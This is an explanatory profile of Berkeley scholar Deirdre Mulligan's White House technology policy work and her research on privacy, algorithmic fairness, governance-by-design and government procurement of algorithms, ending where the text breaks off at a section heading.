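# Deirdre Mulligan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

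## The White House post and Mulligan's work in it

Deirdre Mulligan, a law and information scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, joined President Joe Biden's White House in early 2023. She spent most of her time there as principal deputy US chief technology officer, running the technology team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and held that post when Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2023. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2024), she said she became interested in technology during an internship at the American Civil Liberties Union in the early 1990s. Shortly after law school, she helped found the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that works on civil liberties online. She moved to Berkeley in 2001, ran the law school's technology clinic, and later joined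 the School of Information. Her academic work deals with privacy, the algorithms that governments buy, and systems whose users can question and change what the machine does.

### The office and the post

OSTP advises the president and other senior officials on science and technology and coordinates what federal agencies do in those fields. It is not a regulator, so companies, and usually federal agencies, can ignore its recommendations without breaking any law. Agencies do have to follow memoranda from a different White House office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OSTP's best-known document on AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022, sets out principles for automated systems but has no legal force.

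OSTP's advice gains force when a body with money or legal authority adopts it. In 2024 the office wrote a framework encouraging companies that make DNA to order to check requested sequences for dangerous ones and to screen their customers. Companies could decline, but from 2025, according to a White House summary of October 2024, federal agencies would require anyone they fund to buy synthetic DNA from vendors that follow the framework. An OSTP official's influence is therefore hard to trace, because it tends to appear, if at all, in documents that other people sign.

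The White House described the technology team's job as bringing technical and data expertise into federal policy and coordinating work on AI through the National AI Initiative Office. A US chief technology officer would normally lead the team, but Biden never appointed one, so the principal deputy led it.

Mulligan started one rank below principal deputy. FedScoop reported her first appointment, which included advising the National AI Initiative Office, in late February 2023 in *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*. The policy post had been vacant since Lynne Parker returned to academia in August 2022, MeriTalk noted. Burgan reported for MeriTalk that the last day of the principal deputy, former Twitter general counsel Alexander Macgillivray, was June 8, 2023. Mulligan took over that month. By August, Austin Bonner, Denice Ross and Wade Shen were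 working under her as deputies. Axios had seen an internal email naming Bonner, previously the White House lead on telecommunications and wireless spectrum, to Mulligan's old policy job.

Accounts differ on when Mulligan left. Some give 2024 as the final year. The archived Biden White House page on the technology team still lists Mulligan as principal deputy and director of the National AI Initiative Office. This suggests that Mulligan stayed until the administration ended in January 2025, though offices do not always update their staff pages. Two later biographies, Data & Society's *Deirdre Mulligan* and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Deirdre K. Mulligan*, confirm both titles but give no dates.

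### The AI executive order

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, and it can regulate private companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Its eight principles cover the safety and security of AI systems, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Under most of these principles, Biden assigned tasks to specific agencies.

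The order defines machine learning as techniques for training algorithms to get better at a task on the basis of data. The software derives its decision rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Suppose an employer wants to filter job applications. A programmer can write a rule that rejects anyone without a degree, and anybody who reads the rule can dispute it. With machine learning, the employer supplies records of past applicants and decisions, and the software finds the features that successful applicants had in common. The resulting rule may repeat a preference that nobody at the company would defend.

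The order placed its heaviest duties on developers of what it calls dual-use foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), are useful across many contexts, and could pose a serious risk to security. Biden's examples of such a risk were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The government used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to report their training plans, large computing clusters and safety test results.

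A year later the White House announced that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions on schedule, including every one due by then. The Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute had begun testing major models before release under agreements with two developers. The health department had finished a rule on transparency for predictive algorithms in certified health software, and more than 150 research teams had gained access to computing power and other AI resources through a pilot program. OMB had written rules for agencies' own AI, and a recruitment drive had brought specialists into government. The administration did the counting itself and counted a report or a request for comments the same as a binding regulation, so the total reflects how much work agencies did more than what effect it had.

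Republican lawmakers and industry groups objected in particular to the reporting duty. They argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to steer industrial production in emergencies, and never meant it for supervising software developers. The Commerce Department answered that the act also allows the government to survey the industries on which national defence depends, and based its proposed reporting rule on that power. A broader complaint, which the Republican Party included in its 2024 platform, was that the order held back innovation and pressed left-wing ideas on developers. Biden had tried to address the concern about innovation in the order itself. It commits the government to dealing with AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits", and a good part of it concerns research, visas for foreign experts and competition.

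Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new administration, and three days later told officials to review what agencies had done under it. The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not by itself cancel regulations they had completed under separate laws, such as the one on health software.

No known source documents that Mulligan helped draft the AI executive order. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported from aides that former president Barack Obama had a part in the drafting. When Mulligan spoke about the order while in office, she used "we" for the whole administration and credited the scientists and researchers working in government, but claimed no personal role. As head of OSTP's technology team, she probably had some involvement in the order, but this is an inference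 from her job title.

### Surveillance of workers

Two projects are more directly linked to Mulligan by name. On May 1, 2023, Mulligan, then still deputy for policy, and Jenny Yang, a White House adviser on racial justice and equity, announced in *Hearing from the American People* that OSTP would ask the public about the automated tools employers use to monitor and manage their staff. They first described hospitals that require nurses to wear badges tracking their location, software that records office workers' keystrokes, and scanners that time warehouse packers. They also cited a New York Times investigation that found eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked individual workers' productivity.

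OSTP's *Request for Information* (2023) went into more detail. Its examples included cameras that check whether lawyers are looking at the screen and a program that judges the mood of customers who phone a call center. OSTP acknowledged that such systems can improve safety and help with scheduling, but it also described several ways they can do harm. Workers may rush and get hurt if their employer constantly measures their pace, and they may avoid talking about a union if they know their employer reads staff messages. Monitoring can expose a disability that a worker has chosen not to disclose, or interfere with the accommodations disabled workers are legally entitled to. Employers who use the technology to hold wages down artificially may also break antitrust law.

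OSTP asked workers sixteen questions, including whether their employer had told them about the monitoring, whether they or their union had any say in it, whether the employer had used the data to discipline them, and whether it had used the monitoring during a union drive. It asked employers why they had bought a system, whether they had decided against others, and whether staff could opt out. It asked vendors who checks that their products work. Both workers and employers were also asked about federal funds, probably because the government can attach conditions to its contracts far more easily than it can regulate every workplace.

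Among other things, OSTP wanted to know how common monitoring is, but a public request can't establish that, because people decide for themselves whether to answer. Their answers can show what kinds of monitoring exist and how it feels to work under it.

OSTP extended the deadline to June 29, 2023. Mulligan and Yang had promised to use the responses in new policy, share findings with the public and spread good practice. Later federal documents address the same subject. Biden's October order included a principle that AI should not "encourage undue worker surveillance", and in 2024 the Labor Department issued principles and best practices for AI at work. The White House attributed the Labor Department's work to the executive order and did not mention the request. The timing is consistent with the request having influenced policy, but nothing in those documents confirms this.

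### Facial recognition in policing

The second project began before Mulligan arrived. In May 2022 Biden signed Executive Order 14074 on policing. One section put the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of OSTP jointly in charge of reviewing police use of facial recognition, other biometric technology (identification from the body, as with fingerprints) and algorithms that predict crime. OSTP's technology team took part for the office. In February 2024 Mulligan told the State of the Net conference that "my team and I" were working with the Justice and Homeland Security departments on best practices for state and local police and vendors as well as federal agents (*Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, 2024).

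The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* distinguishes two ways police use facial recognition. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored image to confirm an identity, while a one-to-many search compares it with a whole database. Accuracy depends on image quality and on conditions such as lighting. With a poor image and a large database, a search can point investigators to a stranger who looks similar. A National Academies report, which Mulligan cited in the keynote, found significant concerns about equity, privacy and civil liberties and called for action by both developers and police.

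Outside groups doubted that the departments should write their own limits. In *Overview of EPIC's Comments to DOJ and DHS*, Villegas Bravo (2024) wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that Justice and Homeland Security had a long record of misusing surveillance tools, and urged them to put vulnerable communities at the center of the guidance.

The review produced two publications. The Justice Department covered predictive policing in a chapter of its December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the administration, the department and its partners published a report on biometrics. It describes four kinds of biometric technology, surveys the federal programs that use them, and sets out best practices for police forces at every level of government. The practices concentrate on facial recognition because detailed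 guidelines already existed for DNA, iris scans and fingerprints. They are recommendations, so a local police department can disregard them without breaking a federal rule.

It is again unclear how much of this was Mulligan's. According to Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*, Janice Kephart, who directed a working group on biometrics at Homeland Security, compiled and drafted the report. Mulligan is documented as a participant in the process that led to it.

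### Positions taken in office

Mulligan also set out more general views in the keynote and in the ACM interview a month later. She told the conference that regulation alone cannot produce the technology a democracy needs, so policymakers have to treat the design of technology as one of their tools. A law typically forbids conduct and punishes it afterwards, while a design decision can make the same conduct difficult from the start, or at least visible. She applied this idea to privacy as well, arguing that agencies should update the assessments they write for new information systems to cover AI.

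She also wanted the government to lead by example, and pointed to the rules that OMB was then drafting for agencies' own AI. The argument has some force, because a government that asks companies to test their systems looks foolish if it does not test its own. But those rules rested on executive instructions, so they would last only as long as presidents wanted to keep them. Groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center also thought the government's own record on facial recognition needed correcting.

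The case for technologists in policymaking is the most practical of the three. If technical staff join only when an agency is ready to install a system, someone else has already decided that the agency needs one. Mulligan told ACM that technologists who take part in policymaking help officials see when technology can and can't solve a problem. She gave no example of a project that such advice had stopped, though one would have strengthened her argument.

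Mulligan was a serving official when she gave the keynote and the interview, and the tone of both reflects that. She said in the keynote that the administration was "hitting it out of the park", and much of both texts lists its achievements. They contain very little about the most advanced models. Both mention new standards for safety and security, and in the interview Mulligan referred to a new center for research on AI risks but did not specify the risks. The keynote's examples came from health care, hiring, policing and public benefits. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control do not come up, though Biden had named all three in the order Mulligan was praising.

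### After the White House

Mulligan returned to her professorship at Berkeley. *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (Governor of California, December 2025) lists her as a member of the California Innovation Council, a new group of outside experts advising the state on technology policy. She is in its working group on modernizing government services, which the state's Government Operations Agency leads.

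Her fullest statement on AI policy since leaving office came in March 2026, on a subject the speeches had passed over. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, Mulligan, Marda and Wang (2026) argue that efforts to manage AI risk concentrate too much on models. They borrow a distinction from safety engineering between a harm, which is damage that has happened, and a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to it. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests has reduced a hazard, but whether fewer people get hurt depends on everything else that stands between the model and the victim. They compare this to Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities spent $14.5 billion on a flood control system. The broken levee was one cause of nearly 1,400 deaths, but run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure were also causes, and a better levee does not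 fix those. They conclude that policymakers should start from the harm and work backwards to the places where someone can prevent it.

Mulligan and her co-authors also object to who does the testing. Most frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, leave much of it to the companies that build or use the systems, which lack independence and often lack knowledge of the harm in question. The authors find that even public testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, have drifted towards methods that industry developed. One is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It can reveal flaws but cannot prove that none remain. Their examples of attention to models include the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order, so Mulligan now treats part of a policy she had promoted in office as an example of the problem.

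The essay's worked example is sexual images that people make or share without the consent of the person shown. Those who assemble training data can filter out such images using databases kept by organizations that work with victims, and one clean dataset then serves every model trained on it. Model developers can test for and block forged images of real people. Payment firms can cut off websites that profit from the trade, and under the Take It Down Act of 2025 platforms must remove an image when the victim notifies them. No single company could do all of this. The authors therefore recommend mapping the whole system around a harm before choosing where to act, making those who deploy AI responsible for the risks of their particular uses, requiring or rewarding the involvement of outside experts, and paying for the research and testing facilities this work needs. Several of the measures they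 present as models come from the administration in which Mulligan served, so there is reason to want an outside assessment of how well those measures worked.

Supporters of model-level controls reply, as the authors themselves report, that a safeguard built in during training or at release can reduce the risk from every later use, including misuse that nobody downstream can stop. The authors agree that testing models is necessary but deny that it is enough. The disagreement then depends on how many other checkpoints a given harm has to pass. Abusive images pass through hosts, search engines and payment firms, so they suit the argument well. Biological weapons are a harder case, but OSTP's framework for DNA suppliers shows that a checkpoint can exist outside the model, since a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whatever software helped the customer write it. An equivalent is harder to find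 for cyberattacks. The attacker may need only a capable model and a connection to the target, in which case much more depends on what the developer did before release.

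## Privacy and other values in the design of technology

Much of US privacy law, and nearly every company's privacy policy, treats privacy as a person's control over their own data. A company tells people what it wants to collect, and they agree or go elsewhere. This approach is appealing because people want different amounts of privacy, and if each person chooses, the government does not have to decide how much is good for everyone. Critics usually object that hardly anybody reads the notices, but Mulligan has a different objection, which would apply even if everybody read them.

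In the 2024 interview with ACM, Mulligan pointed out that a company can work out sensitive facts about someone from data that other people share. Suppose a woman goes to a support group for alcoholics and has told no company about it. Four other members install an app and let it read their contacts and location. The company that owns the app sees that all four phones are in the same church hall every Tuesday evening, looks up what meets there, and finds the woman's number in all four address books. It adds her to a list of probable recovering alcoholics and sells the list to a life insurer. The four members consented to share their data, but the woman had no chance to refuse because she never used the app. A right to inspect and correct her file would not help her much either, since she doesn't know the file exists and the guess is accurate.

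In 2018 California police similarly used DNA to identify the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose genetic profiles were in a genealogy database.

Defenders of individual control could extend it to cover inferences. *Needs of the mind* argues for a concept of privacy that covers harm from prediction as well as disclosure. But if the woman can veto what her friends do with their address books, they lose control over their own data. A legislature can avoid that conflict by restricting what companies do with the information. Congress did this in 2008, when it barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information, including relatives' test results. Mulligan's 2026 essay on AI risk takes a similar approach to sexual images shared without consent.

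### Privacy as a contested concept

Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016), in *Privacy is an essentially contested concept*, argue that disagreement about the meaning of privacy is part of the concept. Mulligan does not offer a better definition to replace control. The term "essentially contested concept" comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who introduced it in 1956. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, explains that people who dispute such a concept agree that they are arguing about the same thing and may share some examples, but disagree even about central cases. Democracy is a standard example. One person calls a country democratic because it holds free elections, and another disagrees because rich donors choose the candidates. Both think democracy is good, and more facts about the elections would not settle the argument.

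The three authors consider this useful because it lets the concept change when technology does. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, worried about newspapers and cameras, wrote of a right to be let alone. When governments and companies began keeping computer databases, people who feared them argued that privacy should also cover the handling of records. If everyone had accepted a fixed definition in 1890, these later critics would have needed a new word, without the support that "privacy" had already gathered.

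Lawyers have a good reason to dislike this. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2005) complained that privacy is too vague to guide judges and lawmakers, and that abstract appeals to it lose to concretely stated interests. Mulligan accepted much of this in a talk for the National Science Foundation, saying that ambiguity becomes an excuse for ignoring privacy claims. She proposes asking a set of questions in each dispute, such as what needs protecting, from whom, why and how. In the case of the support group, the fact of membership needs protecting from the data seller and the insurer, because people who fear exposure may not seek help. Those answers suggest banning the sale or use of the information rather than lengthening the consent form.

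This seems a workable answer to Solove, but it leaves the contested concept with a smaller role. Once lawmakers have answered the questions, they are working with a fairly definite meaning of privacy for that one problem. The contested concept explains why they may have to revise the rule in twenty years, but it doesn't help a judge decide a case now.

Another question is which problems count as privacy problems. *Distinguishing Privacy Law* describes a renter who lost an apartment because a screening company's software had pulled in the criminal records of other women. Scholars treat this as a privacy problem, but it could as easily be one of accuracy or consumer protection, and the article argues that the field has no way to tell. *Unity in Privacy Diversity* takes a more favorable view of the variety of privacy definitions, treating each as suited to a particular setting. The boundary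 of privacy still matters in practice if, for example, a regulator has authority only over privacy.

O'Hara doubts that Gallie's term fits privacy at all. He argues that people usually agree about whether someone has privacy and disagree about whether they should have it. He imagines a Scandinavian country that publishes tax returns, where a few well-connected people keep theirs secret. The government could fix this by publishing everyone's returns or no one's. But if it were treating some citizens unjustly, no one would suggest treating everyone unjustly as a fair solution. O'Hara concludes that privacy lacks the settled value that justice has. His argument weakens the philosophical claim more than the practical one, and he calls the paper's framework of questions very valuable.

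### Fairness in law and in computer science

In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) found that "fairness" also means different things in different fields. Lawyers often call a decision fair if it was reached by a proper process, in which the person affected can see the evidence, challenge it and be heard. Computer scientists who work on machine learning tend to mean that some statistic is equal across groups. A lawyer and an engineer can therefore both promise a fair system but mean quite different things by it.

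Even the engineers have several statistical measures of fairness to choose from. The simplest is demographic parity, under which a system accepts the same share of each group. Mulligan and colleagues show that this can mean little, since a model could reach parity by accepting 80 percent of men after studying their applications and 80 percent of women at random.

Better measures conflict with one another. Suppose a program predicts which defendants the police will arrest again in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will be rearrested, and in group B, 20 will be. The program flags 80 percent of these people in each group, which is 40 in A and 16 in B. Its predictions are also equally reliable, as 80 percent of the people it flags in each group are rearrested. It must then have flagged 50 people in A and 20 in B, including 10 and 4 wrongly. Since 50 people in A and 80 in B will not be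 rearrested, such a person has a 20 percent chance of being flagged in A and a 5 percent chance in B. As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ and the program makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three percentages the same in both groups.

Disputes over COMPAS, a commercial program of this kind, became heated partly because the two sides were using different measures of fairness. Mulligan and colleagues suggest treating each statistic as a test for one kind of unfairness, since a system might pass that test and still be unfair. They also offer a list of questions, like the one for privacy, including whom fairness should protect and how it relates to justice. Two people can use the list to see that they disagree about values rather than arithmetic, though someone must still choose between those values.

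### Company privacy officers

In a company, that person is often the chief privacy officer. Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, spent years studying what these officers do. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed US officers whose peers had named them as leaders. Nobody had made a sustained study of how companies manage privacy since 1994. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) extended the research abroad, and their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compares the United States with Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They also spoke to engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators. Mulligan put the total at "scores of interviews" in a talk reported by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff.

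They agreed with critics that US privacy law looked weak and confusing on paper. Yet the American officers said they did more than the law plainly required, partly because it was vague. The Federal Trade Commission can punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without listing them in advance, so a company can't rely on a checklist to comply. An officer could use that uncertainty to win a budget and a say in how products were designed. German law was much stricter, but German officers had similar influence, partly because the law required many firms to appoint a privacy officer and protect that officer's independence. In France and Spain, companies concentrated more on satisfying the regulator's formal requirements, and their officers were less involved in design.

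These findings are hard to generalize. Interviews with admired officers show what is possible at well-run firms but may not reflect practice at the rest. Officers also have an interest in describing their job as important, and the interviews did not measure whether customers' data was any safer. A vague duty could well have the opposite effect at a company with a weak officer and no fear of the regulator. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) argued that officers alone cannot make privacy part of a company's everyday practice. He interviewed engineers and lawyers in less senior roles and found that many understood privacy narrowly, as a matter of notices or data security.

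### Regulating through technology

Governments can also put a value into a product directly, by requiring companies to design it a certain way. An early American example is a mid-1990s law that required telephone companies to build networks the police could tap. Bamberger and Mulligan (2018) call this "surveillance by design" in *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"*. The method is attractive partly because a rule built into a product needs few inspectors to enforce it.

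In their longer article, *Saving governance-by-design* (2018), Mulligan and Bamberger warn about how governments build values into technology. A legislature or agency typically takes up one value at a time, hears from the people who care about it, and settles on a design without asking what else the design will affect. Engineers who could explain those effects are often absent. Users then see only a machine that works in a certain way, not the decision behind it, and changing that decision later may mean replacing equipment across a whole industry.

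The telephone networks illustrate the danger, because access built for the police is also a target for anyone else who wants to listen. In November 2024, six years after the article, US authorities announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests.

Mulligan and Bamberger propose that governments build as little into technology as they can, so that later governments can change course, and that they give priority to human and public rights over narrower aims. Regulators would need enough authority to weigh several values together, and technical staff of their own. Governments should also choose designs in public, as they do when making other laws. All this takes time, and companies will go on making design decisions while the government deliberates. The article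 helps to explain Mulligan's later statement, as an official, that policymakers should treat design as one of their tools, which she made after writing at length about how badly they could use it.

### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 already requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information. The assessment covers what data the agency will collect, how it will store and share the data, and the risks involved. Agencies generally have to publish the assessment, so it also serves as a notice to the public.

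How much this achieves depends on the agency. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan compared the State Department with the Department of Homeland Security. Both were putting radio chips into travel documents, which strangers might then be able to read or track from a distance. The same law applied to both departments, but State's assessment was perfunctory and Homeland Security's was much more thorough. They attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and some independence. A comparison of two departments can't rule out other causes, but the result fits what Bamberger and Mulligan later heard from companies.

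AI makes privacy impact assessments harder to write because an agency can list the data it puts into a system more easily than what the system might infer. Biden's AI executive order therefore told OMB to ask the public how the assessments should change. OMB published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on January 30, after consulting OSTP, the Justice Department and the National Economic Council. It asked about the risks of training and using AI, including inferences and the re-identification of people in anonymous data. It also asked how to avoid duplicating the separate AI impact assessments it was planning.

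Another question concerned data that agencies buy. Guidance from 2003 requires an assessment when an agency systematically adds a purchased database to its own system, but not when an employee occasionally looks something up in a seller's database. An agency could therefore learn a good deal about people from commercial data without having to write an assessment.

Two weeks later, at the State of the Net conference, Mulligan asked the privacy professionals in the audience to send comments by the April 1 deadline, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) did. New questions about AI would achieve little at an agency that was neglecting the existing ones. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) urged OMB to make agencies comply with the existing requirements and to make the assessments more transparent.

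In October 2024 OMB opened a second consultation, on commercial data alone, with *Protecting Privacy When Federal Agencies Use Commercially Available Information* (2024). In November OMB officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had read the comments from the first consultation but had no plan yet to issue new guidance. They wanted to do more research and talk to agencies first. Trump revoked the executive order two months later. Agencies still had to write the assessments, because a statute requires them, but according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OMB had reported no further progress on the guidance by January 2026. OMB's most recent guidance on the assessments dated from 2016.

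GAO had also convened twelve experts, including Mulligan, in January 2025 to discuss AI and privacy. It published their views as a group, so none of the conclusions can be credited to her. One of the ten risks the panel listed is that AI can reveal sensitive information by inferring it from raw data, which resembles the argument she had made to ACM. The experts also warned that agencies were unsure how far they had to involve the public in assessing AI systems, and might start using the technology before dealing with its privacy problems.

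GAO then checked OMB's guidance, including the AI memoranda that the Trump administration issued in April 2025, against ten difficulties the panel had raised. The guidance fully addressed two, the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of using privacy protections on a large scale. It partly addressed the other eight. In March 2026 GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks and help them include AI in their impact assessments, by issuing new guidance or sharing information. OMB did not comment on the draft.

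## Government purchasing of algorithms as policymaking

An agency can settle privacy and other public questions when it buys software. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that governments often make policy when they adopt machine-learning systems, mostly without noticing.

Whoever designs such a system makes decisions that a government would normally treat as policy, such as how many honest people it may wrongly suspect in order to catch one cheat. Agencies usually leave these decisions to a company, because they buy the finished product under rules meant for ordinary goods. Those rules concern price, competition and fairness to bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Federal law also exempts contracts from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. The agency therefore adopts a policy that its experts haven't examined,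 without giving reasons or consulting the public.

Mulligan and Bamberger cite a records study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman to show how little agencies know about the algorithms they buy. Brauneis and Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for documents about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and a detailed account of how it was developed. In most cases, the documents showed that the agency had no access to the algorithm. Most agencies also had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how they would measure success. Six programs are a small sample, and officials may have discussed the software's goals without writing anything down, but a government without a record of its reasons will find it hard to defend them in court.

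### Five kinds of design choice

Mulligan and Bamberger identify five kinds of design choice that can amount to policy: what the system optimizes for, which measurable outcome stands in for the one the agency cares about, what type of model it uses, what data it learns from, and how staff work with its output.

The choice of outcome matters in software that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. Nobody has a full record of who does, so developers use rearrests instead. Research that Mulligan and Bamberger cite found that police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behavior. The software therefore predicts policing as well as crime.

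A model can also import assumptions from another field. PredPol, a program that dozens of US police departments have used to decide where to patrol, borrows its mathematics from seismology and treats a crime like an earthquake that temporarily makes aftershocks nearby more likely. But seismographs detect earthquakes whether or not anyone reports them, while police records omit crimes that victims don't report. The data may also leave out people. A review for California's prison system found that its data from COMPAS, the program in the dispute over fairness measures, excluded eight groups of prisoners with potentially greater needs, including those with mental health classifications.

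The last kind of choice can be as small as a default setting. Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80 percent, though Amazon recommended 99 percent for many police uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches, but the police would miss more real ones. Data can show how often each error happens but not which is worse, so Mulligan and Bamberger want the agency, not the designer, to make that choice.

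### The food stamp shops

Their example of a badly chosen optimization is software that the US Department of Agriculture used to look for fraud in the food stamp program. It searched the records of customers' government debit card transactions for suspicious patterns. In 2002 the department relied on the software's results to disqualify several grocery shops that served mainly Muslim East African communities.

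The department told the shops that it had found "unusual, irregular and/or inexplicable activity". Customers had made large purchases minutes apart, many sales came to an even number of dollars, and a few households had made several very large purchases in a month at a shop with no carts and little counter space. These patterns could suggest that a shop was ringing up false sales and handing out cash.

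Florangela Davila, a reporter for the Seattle Times, found an innocent explanation for each pattern. East African women often shopped in groups of two or three, so their purchases came close together. Many families had no car and bought a lot at once. They might spend $150 on halal meat, even a whole goat, and freeze it for the coming weeks. The amounts were even because they ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. When the department cut off the shops, families who depended on food stamps lost places to buy food that met their religious dietary needs.

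The software compared these shops with a single model of how people buy food. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that the choice between one model for everybody and separate models for different communities was a policy decision, and that nobody had treated it as one. Davila's explanations show that the department needed more than the pattern before it acted, though they do not prove that every shop was honest. The case is weaker as evidence about machine learning in particular, because Mulligan and Bamberger call the system algorithmic but do not say that it learned its criteria from data. A programmer who wrote a rule against even-dollar sales would have made the same mistake.

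### Gender in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*

A Wisconsin judge considered a COMPAS risk assessment when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis objected partly to the program's use of gender, which Wisconsin judges may not treat as a factor in sentencing. The state replied that it gave men and women the same assessment but then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender.

Ranking defendants only against others of the same gender could greatly affect how dangerous they appear. If women generally score lower than men, a raw score that is average for a man might put a woman among the riskiest tenth of women. To a judge who sees only the rankings, she looks much more dangerous than a man with the same score. However, a program that ignores gender may overestimate the risk that women pose. Either choice can be defended, but the courts could not establish which one the developer, Northpointe,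 had made, because the company kept its formula secret.

It was unclear whether COMPAS worked in Wisconsin, because the state had not tested it on local offenders, although a report to the state had stressed the need to do so. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as the reports they received warned them that the model was secret, that no local study had been done, and that research suggested such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a judge without statistical training could make much use of these warnings.

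Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The solicitor general, who represents the federal government there, conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question" but advised the justices to refuse, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The justices declined the case in June 2017. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the question, although it had used the program in thousands of cases.

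Mulligan and Bamberger argue that accuracy alone is not a sufficient legal reason for COMPAS to take account of gender, even if doing so improves predictions for both men and women, because the Supreme Court has refused to let loose statistical generalizations override the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Whether or not they are right, Wisconsin should have been able to say what it had decided and why.

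### The arbitrary and capricious standard

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency has to show that it examined the relevant data and that its explanation connects the facts to the decision, but not that it made the best choice. It must also rely on the reasons it had at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

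An agency that never considered the choices inside a system cannot give reasons for them. The vendor may be able to explain how the software works, but Mulligan and Bamberger distinguish an explanation from a justification. "The program flags even-dollar sales" explains why a shop is on a list, but the agency still has to say why even-dollar sales are a good enough reason to disqualify it.

They want to apply this only to systems that make policy for the public, not to inward-facing ones such as software that manages supplies. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarizes this distinction. To tell the two apart, they ask whether a system limits what officials can decide later, with legal consequences for somebody, and whether it contains a choice that neither the law nor the science determines.

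Both tests come from older cases about formulas and numbers. In 1974 a federal appeals court considered a Parole Board table that gave a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the offense and a score for the prisoner. The court held that the board should have let the public comment, because the table would largely determine its decisions. In 1996 another court rejected an internal Agriculture Department memo that turned a duty to build "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals into a duty to build them eight feet high. The cutoff between medium and high risk in a sentencing program is the same kind of number.

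Other courts have required agencies to defend their technical methods. In 1990 judges sent back a decision on carbon monoxide monitors in mines because the agency had analyzed only one of the two ways a monitor can be wrong. It seems odd to require an agency to give reasons for such a choice when it writes a rule, but not when it buys a product with the same choice built in.

### Expertise, assessments and public engagement

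Few agencies could supply these reasons without help. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend a shared pool of experts, modeled on two teams from the Obama administration. The US Digital Service brought technologists into government for limited periods, and 18F, an office in the General Services Administration, helped agencies build and buy software. A central team could lend staff to agencies and write standard questions for all of them to ask, drawing some from existing law. Lenders who use age in a credit score, for example, already have to validate their system statistically and revalidate it periodically.

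The second remedy is the algorithmic impact assessment. Before adopting a system, the agency would set out the system's important design choices and explain how it had resolved them. Environmental impact statements similarly make an agency examine a project's consequences without forbidding the project. Mulligan and Bamberger insist that experts take part and that the assessment be published. They had already seen how thin a privacy assessment could be when the department writing it lacked specialist staff.

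They also want agencies to involve the public while a system is being designed, for instance with prototypes or simulations that show the effects of different definitions of fairness. The US organ transplant network already comes close to this. Expert committees debate how to allocate organs, and the network publishes the factors and weights in its formulas. Once a system is running, contestable design would let agency staff question and adjust it.

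New York City set up a task force to recommend how to review the algorithms its agencies used. In April 2019, two task force members testified that the city had not identified any of them.

### Contracts, cost and accuracy

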